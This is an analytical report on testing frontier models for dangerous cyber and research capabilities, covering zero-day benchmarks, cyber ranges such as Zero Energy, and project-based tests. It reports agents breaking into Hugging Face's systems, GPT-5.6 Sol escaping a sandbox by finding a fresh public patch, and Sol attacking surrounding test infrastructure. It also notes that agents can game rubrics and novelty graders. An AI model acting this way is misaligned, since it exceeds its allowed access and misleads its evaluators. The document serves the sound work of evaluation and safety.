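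Most open problems can also serve as a test only once. After a solution appears online, later models may train on it, so a correct answer no longer shows that they could have solved the problem themselves. A tester can keep a solution secret and reuse the problem as an ordinary question, but mathematicians want to publish, and when a model finds a zero-day, the tester has to tell the maintainers so that they can fix it.

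Each round also makes the remaining problems less useful. Suppose 1,200 of OpenAI's 4,000 problems were solvable, and the model fully solved 372 of those. Of the 3,628 left, 828 would be solvable, so the solvable share would fall from 30% to about 23%. A later model would then face a harder set with a larger share of impossible problems, and a lower score wouldn't show that it was weaker.

Problems with a numerical record last longer as tests. For more than a decade, mathematicians had known that there are infinitely many pairs of prime numbers at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced the bound to 240, and according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model helped reduce it to 186. The next model can try to beat 186. But it can start from Astra's proof, and each further reduction may be harder or easier than the last, so the size of the improvement is a poor measure of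 how much better the new model is.

### Testing several models on the same fresh batch

Testers can avoid much of this difficulty by giving several models the same new problems at the same time. First Proof, a project that poses real open problems in mathematics to AI systems, makes this possible, as does the set of open problems in FrontierMath. If a batch comes out in June, every model available then can attempt it before any solution appears.

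A tester can compare models without knowing how many problems are impossible, because every model fails those. Suppose two models attempt 20 problems, and one solves six while the other solves none. If the models were equally able, each of the six would have been equally likely to be solved by either model. The chance that a particular model would solve all six is then 1 in 64, however many of the other 14 are impossible.

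OpenAI made a similar comparison in cybersecurity, although with known software vulnerabilities. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn one into a working exploit. Astra scored 100% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. Because the models might have seen older vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a new version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Astra's score fell to 39.0% and Sol's to 5.5%.

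The lower scores could mean that training had helped on the original test, or that the new vulnerabilities were harder to exploit. Either way, Astra had saturated the original test, and the new set separates the models better, with Astra succeeding about seven times as often. A tester who repeats this has to make sure the newest model's training ended before the batch appeared, or that model will have an unfair advantage.

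Such comparisons show which model is stronger, but a capability threshold refers to a fixed level of ability. A developer can partly address this by including an older model that has already been widely used. If the new model solves no more of a large batch of fresh problems than the old one, the developer has some reason to think it adds little danger, provided the batch tests the relevant skill. If it solves many more, the older model's safety case no longer covers it, but the comparison alone can't show whether it has crossed the threshold.

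This also requires developers to keep old models available and rerun them on each batch. Otherwise, testers can't tell whether a change in scores comes from the models or the problems.

### Which hazardous skills have a checker

Open problems are most useful for testing dangerous capabilities when the hazardous skill itself produces something that a tester can check safely. This is common in cybersecurity and much rarer in biology.

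| Skill | Available check | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software | Run the exploit on an isolated copy | The tester must contain the exploit and report any new vulnerability |
| Breaking a cryptographic scheme | Decrypt a message or verify a proof | A success could endanger data that people still protect with the scheme |
| Designing a protein for a given function | Make it and measure what it does | Slow, and suitable only for harmless proteins |
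| Predicting the results of biology experiments | Compare with unpublished results | Few results are available, and the experiments must be harmless |
| Inventing a new biological threat | None that is safe to run | A full check would require creating the threat |

For the last skill, evaluators have to rely on judgement. OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards off. The experts gave the model brief, open-ended prompts, like those someone without specialized knowledge might write, and looked for sensitive information about existing and new threats. They concluded, in the passage Turner quotes, that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel scenarios.

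That verdict is useful, but it rests on two people's opinion of ideas that nobody should test. The experts might miss a workable idea because it was unfamiliar, or be impressed by one that would fail in the laboratory. OpenAI also kept the specific findings secret for safety reasons, so other specialists can't review them. The short prompts were meant to imitate a beginner, so the result is weaker evidence of what an expert could get from the same model.

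Builders can use proxy tasks whose answers can be checked. EUREKA-Bench, for example, scores a model's new methods in computational biology by how accurately they predict results the model hasn't seen. Unsolved mathematics is a more distant proxy. It tests whether a model can find a new idea and carry out a long argument without a mistake. Both skills could help an attacker, and progress in some areas of mathematics could weaken encryption directly. But the skills don't seem to transfer evenly. GPT-6 Astra helped improve results on prime numbers that nobody had improved for years, yet two months later the experts still judged its successor weak at inventing biological threats. A developer who used mathematics alone to estimate that risk would probably have overestimated it.

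## Finding unknown software vulnerabilities as a test

Testers can measure this hazardous skill directly, without a proxy task, by having a model search for zero-days, which are unknown flaws in real software, and exploit them. They can confirm a success by running the exploit. If the software is widely used, skilled people have already searched the same code, often for money. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) reports that Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a given flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Few other hazardous skills can be tested with all these advantages, and zero-day discovery has become the most developed test above expert level.

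The best-known results come from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic used to search widely used software for flaws. The oldest flaw it found had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. VentureBeat describes a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Automated testing tools had run the faulty code five million times without triggering the flaw, and the search that found it cost about $10,000. SecureWorld reported in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* that thousands more findings were still going through disclosure in April 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave the model to selected companies and open-source developers through a defensive program, Project Glasswing, instead of releasing it generally.

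These discoveries are strong evidence of ability, but they don't measure how much ability a model has. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that Anthropic relied on a search for zero-days because no public test of exploit writing was hard enough for the model. They would have preferred a precise benchmark.

### Turning a search into a measurement

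Irregular is a security lab that tests models for several developers. Its *FrontierCyber* explains that an open-ended search for vulnerabilities is a poor benchmark because the results depend on the choice of system, the timing, the tools and luck. Irregular's test, also called FrontierCyber, uses real phones, databases and other systems, but fixes the starting point, goal and budget so that every model faces the same task.

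The difficulty of the test depends largely on the target, and testers can't know it in advance because no flaw has been planted. Irregular estimates the difficulty from features such as how much scrutiny the code has had, how complex the system is and how strong its defenses are, then compares the estimates with what models achieve.

The model works on an isolated copy of the target. Isolation protects outsiders: agents running a test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The newer version of ExploitGym that OpenAI used for Astra keeps the environment offline throughout each run. Isolation also stops the model from looking up flaws that others have already found. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a test in which OpenAI's earlier model had to escape from a sandbox, a restricted environment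 for running code. The model searched the software's public repository and noticed a repair that the maintainers had made 55 minutes before the test began. The test system still had the flaw, and the model found the hidden flag five hours after the repair appeared. This is an alarming skill, but it isn't zero-day discovery, because the maintainers already knew about the flaw.

Testers then have to set a budget. A cost limit penalizes expensive models, and a time limit penalizes those on slow servers. Lee and Brumley report that ExploitGym's two-hour limit let some models take about eight times as many turns as others. They therefore allow each model 300 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning plus one use of a tool. But a turn limit can also lower a model's score. On a later version of their test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% under the limit and 11.5% when OpenAI relaxed it.

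Automatic confirmation usually depends on a secret that only a successful attacker could read. The target creates a new random secret for each run, so the model can't guess it or reuse an earlier one. CatastropheBench, a test from the security company ZeroPath, also replays the finished exploit on two fresh copies of the target, one built on a different version of Linux. An exploit that works on only one copy gets half the credit.

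Many different inputs can crash a program through the same flaw, so a tester who counts crashes will overstate the number of discoveries. Testers can avoid this by tracing each crash to its cause. When OpenAI ran SEC-bench Pro, a set of 183 known flaws in browser engines, it used a second agent to check whether fixing the faulty code would stop the crash the model had triggered. Testers can use the same check to remove duplicates, because if one fix stops two crashes, that suggests they share a flaw.

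Severity matters as well, because many flaws that crash a program are of little use to an attacker. Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench has five difficulty levels. The model has to reach the faulty code, trigger the flaw, gain some control of memory inside the engine's sandbox, extend that control outside it, and run its own code. A program, rather than a human or model, checks 16 achievements across these levels. FrontierCyber grades partial progress by placing markers where the model shouldn't be able to see them. For example, Irregular installs an app with a unique name on a phone. If a model with access only to the browser mentions that name in its reasoning, it has probably found a leak.

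### From planted flaws to unknown ones

A test that uses known flaws is easier to grade than one that uses unknown flaws, but it is less like what an attacker does. The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defense research agency DARPA that ended in 2025, used flaws that the organizers had planted in open-source software. Planting flaws lets the tester measure what share of them a system finds. In the final, the competing systems found 54 planted flaws and 18 real ones. However, planted flaws may not resemble those that programmers make by accident.

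CyberGym, from the University of California, Berkeley, uses 1,507 real flaws in 188 open-source projects. The model gets the code and a short description of the flaw, and must write an input that triggers it. The best systems succeeded about 20% of the time when the test came out in 2025. By April 2026 Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. In August TrendAI, a security vendor, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.5% and that its own system scored more than 12 points higher, so the test is nearly saturated.

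Because CyberGym describes the flaw to the model, it provides little evidence about whether the model could have found it unaided. Stanford CRFM's *BountyBench* (2025) varies how much the model is told about 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The tasks range from finding a flaw with no hint, as with a zero-day, to exploiting a named one. Even when the model gets no hint, the flaw is already public, so the model's training data may have included a description of it.

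ExploitBench and ExploitGym, both from May 2026, test whether a model can turn a flaw into an attack when it is told about the flaw from the start. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) uses 898 flaws in ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). With standard defenses switched off and a two-hour limit, Mythos Preview exploited 157 and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. Switching the defenses on reduced success substantially but did not eliminate it. By September, Astra succeeded on 42.4% of a slightly smaller version with no time limit.

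ExploitGym gives credit only if a judge model confirms that the exploit used the intended flaw. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview captured the secret in 226 tasks, but in 69 of them, almost a third, it got in some other way. Excluding those 69 makes sense for measuring whether a model can exploit a given flaw, but 226 is the better number for judging danger, because an attacker doesn't care which flaw works.

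One ExploitBench result allows a rare direct comparison with specialists. For one flaw, Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, while the published exploits depended on chance. Lee had privately discussed the same approach with the person who wrote the original exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

Testing a model on flaws disclosed after its training ended is closer to testing real discovery, because the model can't have memorized them, but these flaws aren't necessarily hard. Anthropic used 12 such flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 within eight attempts each, so the test was saturated for that model from the start.

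### The fall from 100% to 39%

In May, GPT-5.5 was the only one of eight public models that exploited any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws to run its own code. It succeeded on one flaw, and only when it used OpenAI's own agent software. Mythos Preview succeeded on 18. Less than four months later, Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

Some of that score may come from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to get in. OpenAI's newer version of the test reduces this risk by using 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on that version.

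The two tests are scored differently, so we can't assume that memorization explains the whole difference. ExploitBench gives full credit for a flaw if any one of five attempts succeeds. The newer test's score of 39.0% can't be a count of flaws exploited at least once, because 39.0% of 20 flaws is 7.8. It is presumably an average over repeated attempts. If Astra had a 39% chance on every flaw in each attempt, it would exploit about 92% of them at least once in five independent attempts. If it always succeeded on the same flaws and always failed on the rest, five attempts would still give about 39%. The figure comparable to 100% could be anywhere between about 39% and 92%.

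The newer test is also stricter, since it includes official Chrome releases and some of its flaws may not allow a full exploit. If only 12 of the 20 flaws allowed one, Astra's score would be 65% of the highest possible score.

A tester could separate the effect of memory from that of difficulty by scoring old and new flaws the same way and sorting them by disclosure date. If memory accounts for much of the difference, success should drop sharply after the training data cutoff. A gradual decline, or none, would point to other causes.

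Even without that analysis, the fresh flaws are a better guide to what Astra could do with a flaw that becomes public next week. But relaxing the turn limit for GPT-5.6 Sol reduces Astra's lead over it from a factor of seven in the original scores to about 3.4.

Astra also found two zero-days during the test and used them in its exploits, though the task was to exploit flaws that were already public. A tester who wants to measure only the use of known flaws has to check whether the exploits use unknown ones, as ExploitGym's judge does.

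### Unknown flaws in real systems

FrontierCyber gives the most detailed public comparison on real systems. Most of its challenges require a model to find an unknown flaw, though some allow it to exploit a known one in a realistic setup. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
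|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The predictions of difficulty were not very accurate. Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular anticipated such errors and recommends judging a model by the whole set of challenges. The score of zero on the Elite challenges is also weak evidence, because there were only seven. A model with a 35% chance of solving each one would fail all seven about 5% of the time.

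Irregular found that Astra could compromise a range of widely used systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. In one case, Astra took control of a process in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox. With the sandbox on, an attacker would have needed another flaw to escape it.

CatastropheBench had given an even lower result in July, before Astra's release. In *Introducing CatastropheBench* (2026), ZeroPath gave GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 the current versions of seven programs that much of the internet depends on, such as web servers and databases, along with older versions from 2010 and 2015. Neither model took over any of them in 19 runs, although Opus 5 refused to attempt ten. ZeroPath had expected the older versions to be easier. It also ran two deliberately vulnerable systems to check that its setup could register a success, so a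 faulty setup is a less likely explanation for the zeros.

OpenAI tested Astra with a much larger budget and got a different result. It gave the model the source code of a hardened browser, web access and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of the model that work on parts of a task. OpenAI's specialists supervised for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit, but the build it had attacked turned out to lack some of the usual defenses. Astra took 12 more hours to adapt the exploit to the official release, where the exploit escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In a separate test, Astra found several unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and gained full control from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

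The larger budget may explain why OpenAI saw a success that Irregular did not. The two organizations may also mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI withheld the product names and configurations because some systems may still be unpatched, so outside specialists can't easily compare the targets.

### How OpenAI reached its Critical determination

On 1 September, OpenAI declared that the Critical threshold had been met, after earlier being unable to rule it out. It cited the benchmark results and the searches for zero-days in the browser and the operating system. The searches are the more relevant evidence because the threshold concerns unknown flaws in hardened systems, whereas ExploitBench uses known flaws.

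Deciding whether the model met the threshold still required judgment, because the threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems and OpenAI described complete attacks on two. Irregular's finding is also evidence that the model did not literally meet it. But browsers and operating systems are among the most heavily defended software in wide use, and a model that breaks both without guidance can probably break many others. Unnecessary safeguards would delay the model and frustrate some users, but missing safeguards would be a worse mistake because attackers could use the model against systems that nobody had patched.

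Besides the pause and the wider monitoring it had announced in August, OpenAI encrypted Astra's model files, isolated high-risk work and required alignment tests before internal use. It also delayed a large training run for future versions of Astra until 28 August. These measures address attacks the model might start on its own, as well as theft and misuse. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had built simulated tests from ExploitGym's hardest tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, attacked the surrounding infrastructure in about half of them, while Astra never did.

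OpenAI began the release on 3 September despite this determination. It trained the public version to refuse requests for working exploits and added monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions. It planned to give vetted defenders a less restricted version through its Daybreak Blue program. When OpenAI tested requests for exploits that demonstrate a flaw, Astra completed 2.4% under the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. These safeguards therefore depend heavily on how well OpenAI vets the people who receive access.

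### Tools, missing flaws and human effort

Some security researchers object that these tests measure the software around a model as much as the model. A researcher writing for APNIC (2026), the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, used a specialized workflow to reproduce several Mythos-era discoveries with older and open-weight models, and also found new zero-days. The new zero-days are stronger evidence than the reproductions, because a vulnerability is easier to find when the researcher already knows it exists. TrendAI's CyberGym result also supports the objection, because about 30% of its proofs used no language model.

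Software explains only some of the differences between models. Lee and Brumley gave each model the same tools, and Mythos Preview did far better than the public models. Testers should keep the surrounding software the same when comparing models, but they need the best software available to rule out a capability, since an attacker could use it too. Letting the model decide when to stop can also understate its ability, according to *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), which studied open-weight models on ExploitBench.

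Testers don't know how many undiscovered flaws a program contains, so a model that finds five may have found all of them or one in a hundred. Testers could estimate the total with a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one search finds 30 flaws, a second finds 20, and 10 appear in both. The second search found a third of the flaws from the first. If the searches are independent and all flaws are equally easy to find, the second search also found about a third of all the flaws in the program, so the total is about 60.

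But models with similar training may not search independently. Irregular noticed that GPT-5.5 had already identified the most severe of the flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found. When two searches tend to find the same flaws, they overlap more and the estimate is too low.

The OpenBSD flaw's age is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't show how many hours specialists spent on the lines that contained the flaw. For FFmpeg, automated tools made the five million failed runs. If a specialist costs $1,000 a day, the $10,000 spent on the FFmpeg search would have paid for ten days of human work on the same code. Nobody has reported running that comparison. Irregular estimated that one database flaw found by GPT-5.6 Sol would have taken an experienced practitioner several days, which suggests that individual experts can find at least some zero-days.

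Finding a way into one program is also only part of an attack. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* that current tests cover only the "bare bones fundamentals". Results on Irregular's smaller, single-skill challenges support distinguishing between breaking in and the rest of an attack. Astra succeeded on every attempt in vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on 52% of attempts to avoid detection, compared with Sol's 51%.

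## Hardened networks with no planted way in

To test the rest of an attack, evaluators use a cyber range, a simulated network where a model can try attacks without harming anyone. The model starts with a little access and has to work through many machines to reach a goal, such as a protected database. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that experts build the network and arrange its weaknesses in a chain, so that each step makes the next possible.

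AISI's best-known range is The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a small company. It has about 20 machines and 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it.

AISI scores a run by counting the steps the model completes and plotting them against the tokens it uses (tokens are the small pieces of text a model reads and writes). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, which reuses AISI's data, groups the 32 steps into nine milestones and scores progress by those. Partial scores distinguish between models that all fail to finish. But a model that gets stuck on one step never reaches the later ones, even if it could do them easily. AISI also points out that a model may stall because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan coherent, and the step count doesn't show which.

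### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The three complete runs raise that average, so the seven failed runs must have averaged about 18 steps. AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit, so a higher limit would probably have produced more complete runs.

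A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With 32 steps, a small gain in reliability at each step can double the completion rate. If every step had the same independent chance of success, a model would need a 96.3% chance per step to finish 30% of its runs and 98.4% to finish 60%. The improvement could also be partly luck, since the chance of two equally able models differing by this much is more than one in ten.

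In May the newer version also became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's range for industrial control systems, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching the industrial equipment, so its failure was not evidence that it lacked industrial skills. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that AI models have since met every objective in eight scenarios on physical equipment in an isolated industrial laboratory run by the consulting firm Booz Allen.

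### What a planted path can't test

AISI planted a way through The Last Ones. This guarantees that the range can be solved, so testers can learn something about a model when it fails. The planted path also lets them count the steps and estimate how long a person would take.

Whoever builds a cyber range can plant only weaknesses they already know about. They can lengthen the path or hide each weakness better, and hiding can make a range very hard because concealing a flaw is often much easier than finding it. But a model can still solve the range using only methods its builder understands. The model might discover a different route, but there is little incentive to look for one when the planted route is easier. Results from a range with a planted path are therefore weak evidence about whether a model meets the part of the Critical cybersecurity threshold that concerns novel attacks.

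The early ranges also had weak defenses. Nobody was watching the network, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI acknowledged in April that ranges like these would soon stop distinguishing between the strongest models, and said it would build hardened ones.

### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether models can find and exploit an attack path that nobody intentionally planted. The designers worked out what attacks the company should expect and defended against them (threat modelling), and experts then reviewed the security design.

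AISI spent about five months designing, building and securing the network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the US security company SpecterOps helped build it and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software that automatically blocks suspicious activity on individual machines.

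AISI gave each model the goal of gaining administrative control of the research section, but no suggested method, login details or internet access. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both Astra models solved the range in every completed run.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
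| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No solves | No solves |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing power. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

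The success rate no longer separates the two Astra models, but GPT-6.2 Astra took just over a third as long as its predecessor and cost about 40% as much. Testers can keep using a saturated range to compare models this way for a while, although a faster solution doesn't show that a model could solve a harder network.

Twelve successes in twelve runs make it very likely that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy is above about 78%. But all the runs used the same network. If that network has one serious weakness that Astra is good at finding, Astra would succeed every time and might still fail on most other hardened networks. AISI would learn more about how Astra performs on hardened networks from one run on each of twelve different networks than from twelve runs on one, but each new network takes months to build.

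AISI was struck that the models formed hypotheses about the defenses, ran experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in any earlier range. This may be partly because the earlier ranges didn't require it, since a model can follow a planted path with known techniques. But GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same network and failed, so the models' ability matters too.

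### What AISI left out or switched off

AISI tested all three models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't show what an ordinary user could do with the public version. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on high-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who want broader access, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

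Zero Energy's most important omission is a security team. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or shut the attacker out. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took more than 15 hours, which would give a team watching the network around the clock plenty of time to respond. GPT-6 Astra's 52% success rate at avoiding detection in Irregular's challenges gives some reason to think a team would notice an attack. If an attack required four separate evasions, each with an independent 52% chance of success, about 7% of attacks would go unnoticed.

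Even a 7% success rate might not reassure defenders much, because at $168 per attempt, an attacker with an unrestricted model would spend about $2,400 for each success. The attacker would need many targets and would alert most of them, but some criminals already work this way. This is only a rough illustration, since Irregular's challenges may be easier or harder than evading a real team of defenders.

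A misconfiguration also helped the models by letting them reach protected internal systems from the start. AISI had meant them to break into the company's outward-facing machines first. The models were effectively in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. Security professionals often test networks this way, because real attackers can get a foothold by stealing a password or tricking an employee. The result is still good evidence of what the models can do inside a network, but it provides little evidence of whether they could have broken in.

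This matters for the Critical threshold. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating because the models devised and carried out a new end-to-end attack on a hardened target from a high-level goal. But the models skipped the outer defenses, so "end-to-end" overstates what they did. OpenAI's earlier search for unknown browser flaws partly fills this gap by showing that GPT-6 Astra can break into a well-defended program. That was a separate test, though, and combining the two stages might be harder than doing either alone.

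AISI also made smaller compromises. It switched off a set of Windows protections that didn't work well on simulated machines, including one for login details. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, so the models could have used flaws that a careful company would have fixed by November. AISI didn't ask the models to steal data, stay hidden or cause damage after taking control.

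Other differences from a real company could make the range easier or harder. Zero Energy is small, so an attacker has less to search. It also has no employees to deceive, no cloud services and none of the forgotten old systems through which attackers get into many organizations. A real company of the same size with equally good defenses might therefore be easier to attack, at least until someone noticed the attack.

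Zorz reports that AISI treats its findings as a minimum, since better software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the model's performance. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or different prompts.

### Harder than experts can manage, or only untried

Removing the planted path can make a range require more than its author knows, but it doesn't always. The network might contain a mistake that any competent attacker would find in an afternoon, or it might have no way in at all. The Astra models' success showed that Zero Energy has a way in, which makes Sol's failures more informative.

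No human team is known to have attempted Zero Energy. Thesis9 points out that the five months some news coverage compared with the five-hour solution were spent building the test, not trying to pass it. AISI can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, and it hasn't published an estimate of how long a human would need, like the 20 hours for the earlier range.

The security review is some indirect evidence that the models probably used something the experts missed, since the experts looked for weaknesses in the design and would presumably have fixed any serious ones they noticed. But reviewing a design is different from attacking the finished network for 15 hours with the freedom to experiment. The misconfiguration was also an ordinary setup error that got into the finished range despite this care, so other ordinary errors could have too.

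The models' original research is better evidence of difficulty, because it suggests that known techniques weren't enough. But skilled human attackers also do original research, and a team of them might have solved the range in a week or two. On the current evidence, Zero Energy is harder than what its builders expected a model to solve, but nobody has tested human experts on it.

For some purposes, price matters more than the comparison with experts. If a specialist costs $1,000 a day, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost about as much as an hour and twenty minutes of the specialist's time. An attack that a human team could also carry out becomes much more dangerous when someone can repeat it this cheaply. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity addresses this danger. The Critical threshold depends more on whether the attack was new, which a human attempt would help settle.

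### Planned versions and what they would measure

The next version of Zero Energy will have two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. If a model succeeds from the inside but fails from the outside, AISI will know that the outer defenses stopped it. AISI also expects to test models from other developers, since it has so far run only OpenAI's models on the range.

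In April, the UK AI Security Institute said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. These would fill the largest gap in Zero Energy, but they are harder to operate. Human defenders would have needed roughly 185 hours to watch all of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, assuming the median run length was typical. They would also have learned from each run, making later runs harder for the model.

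AI defenders would be cheaper than human ones and could start every run with no memory of the last. But the score would depend on the defender as much as the attacker, so testers would have to use the same defender for every model they compare. They would also need to replace it as defenses improve, or the range would no longer resemble a well-protected company.

AISI could also make Zero Energy harder by fixing whatever the Astra models exploited and running the range again. Each round would remove the routes that models can already find, without anyone having to imagine a new attack. Eventually there might be no route left, and testers couldn't tell whether a model failed for that reason or because it wasn't good enough. To guard against this, AISI could include software with a serious flaw that became public only after the models' training ended, and confirm that the flaw opens a route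 to the goal. The range would then have a known solution that its builders didn't invent and the models couldn't have memorized.

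## The case for whole research projects as tests

GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on Zero Energy took a median of about 15 hours, and each step built on information the model had already gathered about the network. Research projects test this kind of sustained work in other fields. The tester gives a goal, some data and a budget to an agent, a model that uses tools and works through many steps by itself. The agent plans the work and submits a finished product, such as a working program or the results of a series of experiments.

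The main argument for testing with whole projects is that causing serious harm, like finishing a project, takes a long series of decisions that each depend on the last, and separate questions can't measure whether a model can complete such a series. Suppose a project needs 50 correct decisions in a row. A model that gets each one right 95% of the time and never corrects its mistakes would finish about 8% of its projects. If it corrected four out of five mistakes, it would finish about 60%. A test made of 50 separate questions could give the same score in both cases.

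Agents also change who could do such work. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that biosecurity researchers used to separate the risk that chatbots gave novices access to existing knowledge from the risk that specialized biological tools could help experts design something worse. Agents blur this division because they can operate the tools and carry out long tasks for people who couldn't do either.

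Some evidence suggests that knowing a field and running a project in it are different skills. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. In each task, an agent gets the records that existed when the laboratory had to make a decision, and chooses the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria, and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge to do so.

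Some projects are replications, in which the agent tries to match a published result. The tester can then compare the agent's result with a number that somebody has already reached. Other projects are open-ended, and the tester scores how good or how new the result is. An open-ended project has no ceiling in principle, since its author doesn't need to know the best possible answer, but whether it has one in practice depends on how the tester grades it.

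### Rubrics, held-out data and novelty

A rubric divides a project into small criteria, and a person or another model marks each one as met or not. This gives partial credit to an agent that does most of the work and then fails. But as with the rubrics for World-Class Biology, good work can lose marks if the rubric's author didn't foresee it, which brings back the human ceiling that projects were supposed to remove. *LabBench*, for example, bases its 20 to 22 criteria per task on what the laboratory decided, so an agent that chose a better experiment could lose marks.

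Agents can also score points without completing the project. If half the weight is for writing the parts of a program, an agent can score 50% with a program that doesn't run. A model acting as judge may give credit for a confident report even when there is no result. Some criteria may not measure the agent's ability. *ClaroAI-Bench* tests whether agents can reproduce the findings of 35 biomedical papers, but its rubric includes data accessibility and code availability, which depend partly on what the papers' authors released.

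Testers can avoid most of these problems by measuring the finished product on held-out data, which the agent never sees. No one has to judge the method, and a result can be better than anything the tester could produce. The weakness is that the agent may improve the measured number at the expense of everything else the product is for.

Neither method shows whether the agent did something new, which matters for thresholds that concern novel threats. To check for novelty, a grader compares the agent's approach with existing work. An agent can fool the grader by renaming a known method, borrowing from an obscure paper, or adding an unusual component that does nothing.

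### PaperBench and its human comparison

The best-known replication test is PaperBench, which Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. Scale AI, a data company, describes it as a test of skills an agent would need to do its own AI research. The agent reads a machine-learning paper and has to write the code and reproduce the experiments without using the original code. The test covers 20 papers, and a model grades the agent's work against 8,316 criteria that the test builders wrote with the papers' authors.

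The best agent at the time scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for PhDs in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours, taking the best of three attempts. OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6% on the same papers. o1 led early, but the people overtook it as they kept working. This was good evidence that the agents of 2025 couldn't sustain a long project. Models have changed too much since then for the comparison to apply to current ones.

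OpenAI later used a ten-paper version, PaperBench-10, as one of four self-improvement tests for its GPT-5.2-Codex model. The most useful recent results on replication come from biology.

### Rebuilding biological tools from a paper

*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of SecureBio and the UK AI Security Institute, tests whether agents can rebuild published biological AI tools. Some developers withhold a tool's code to prevent misuse, but this protection fails if an agent can rebuild the tool from the paper.

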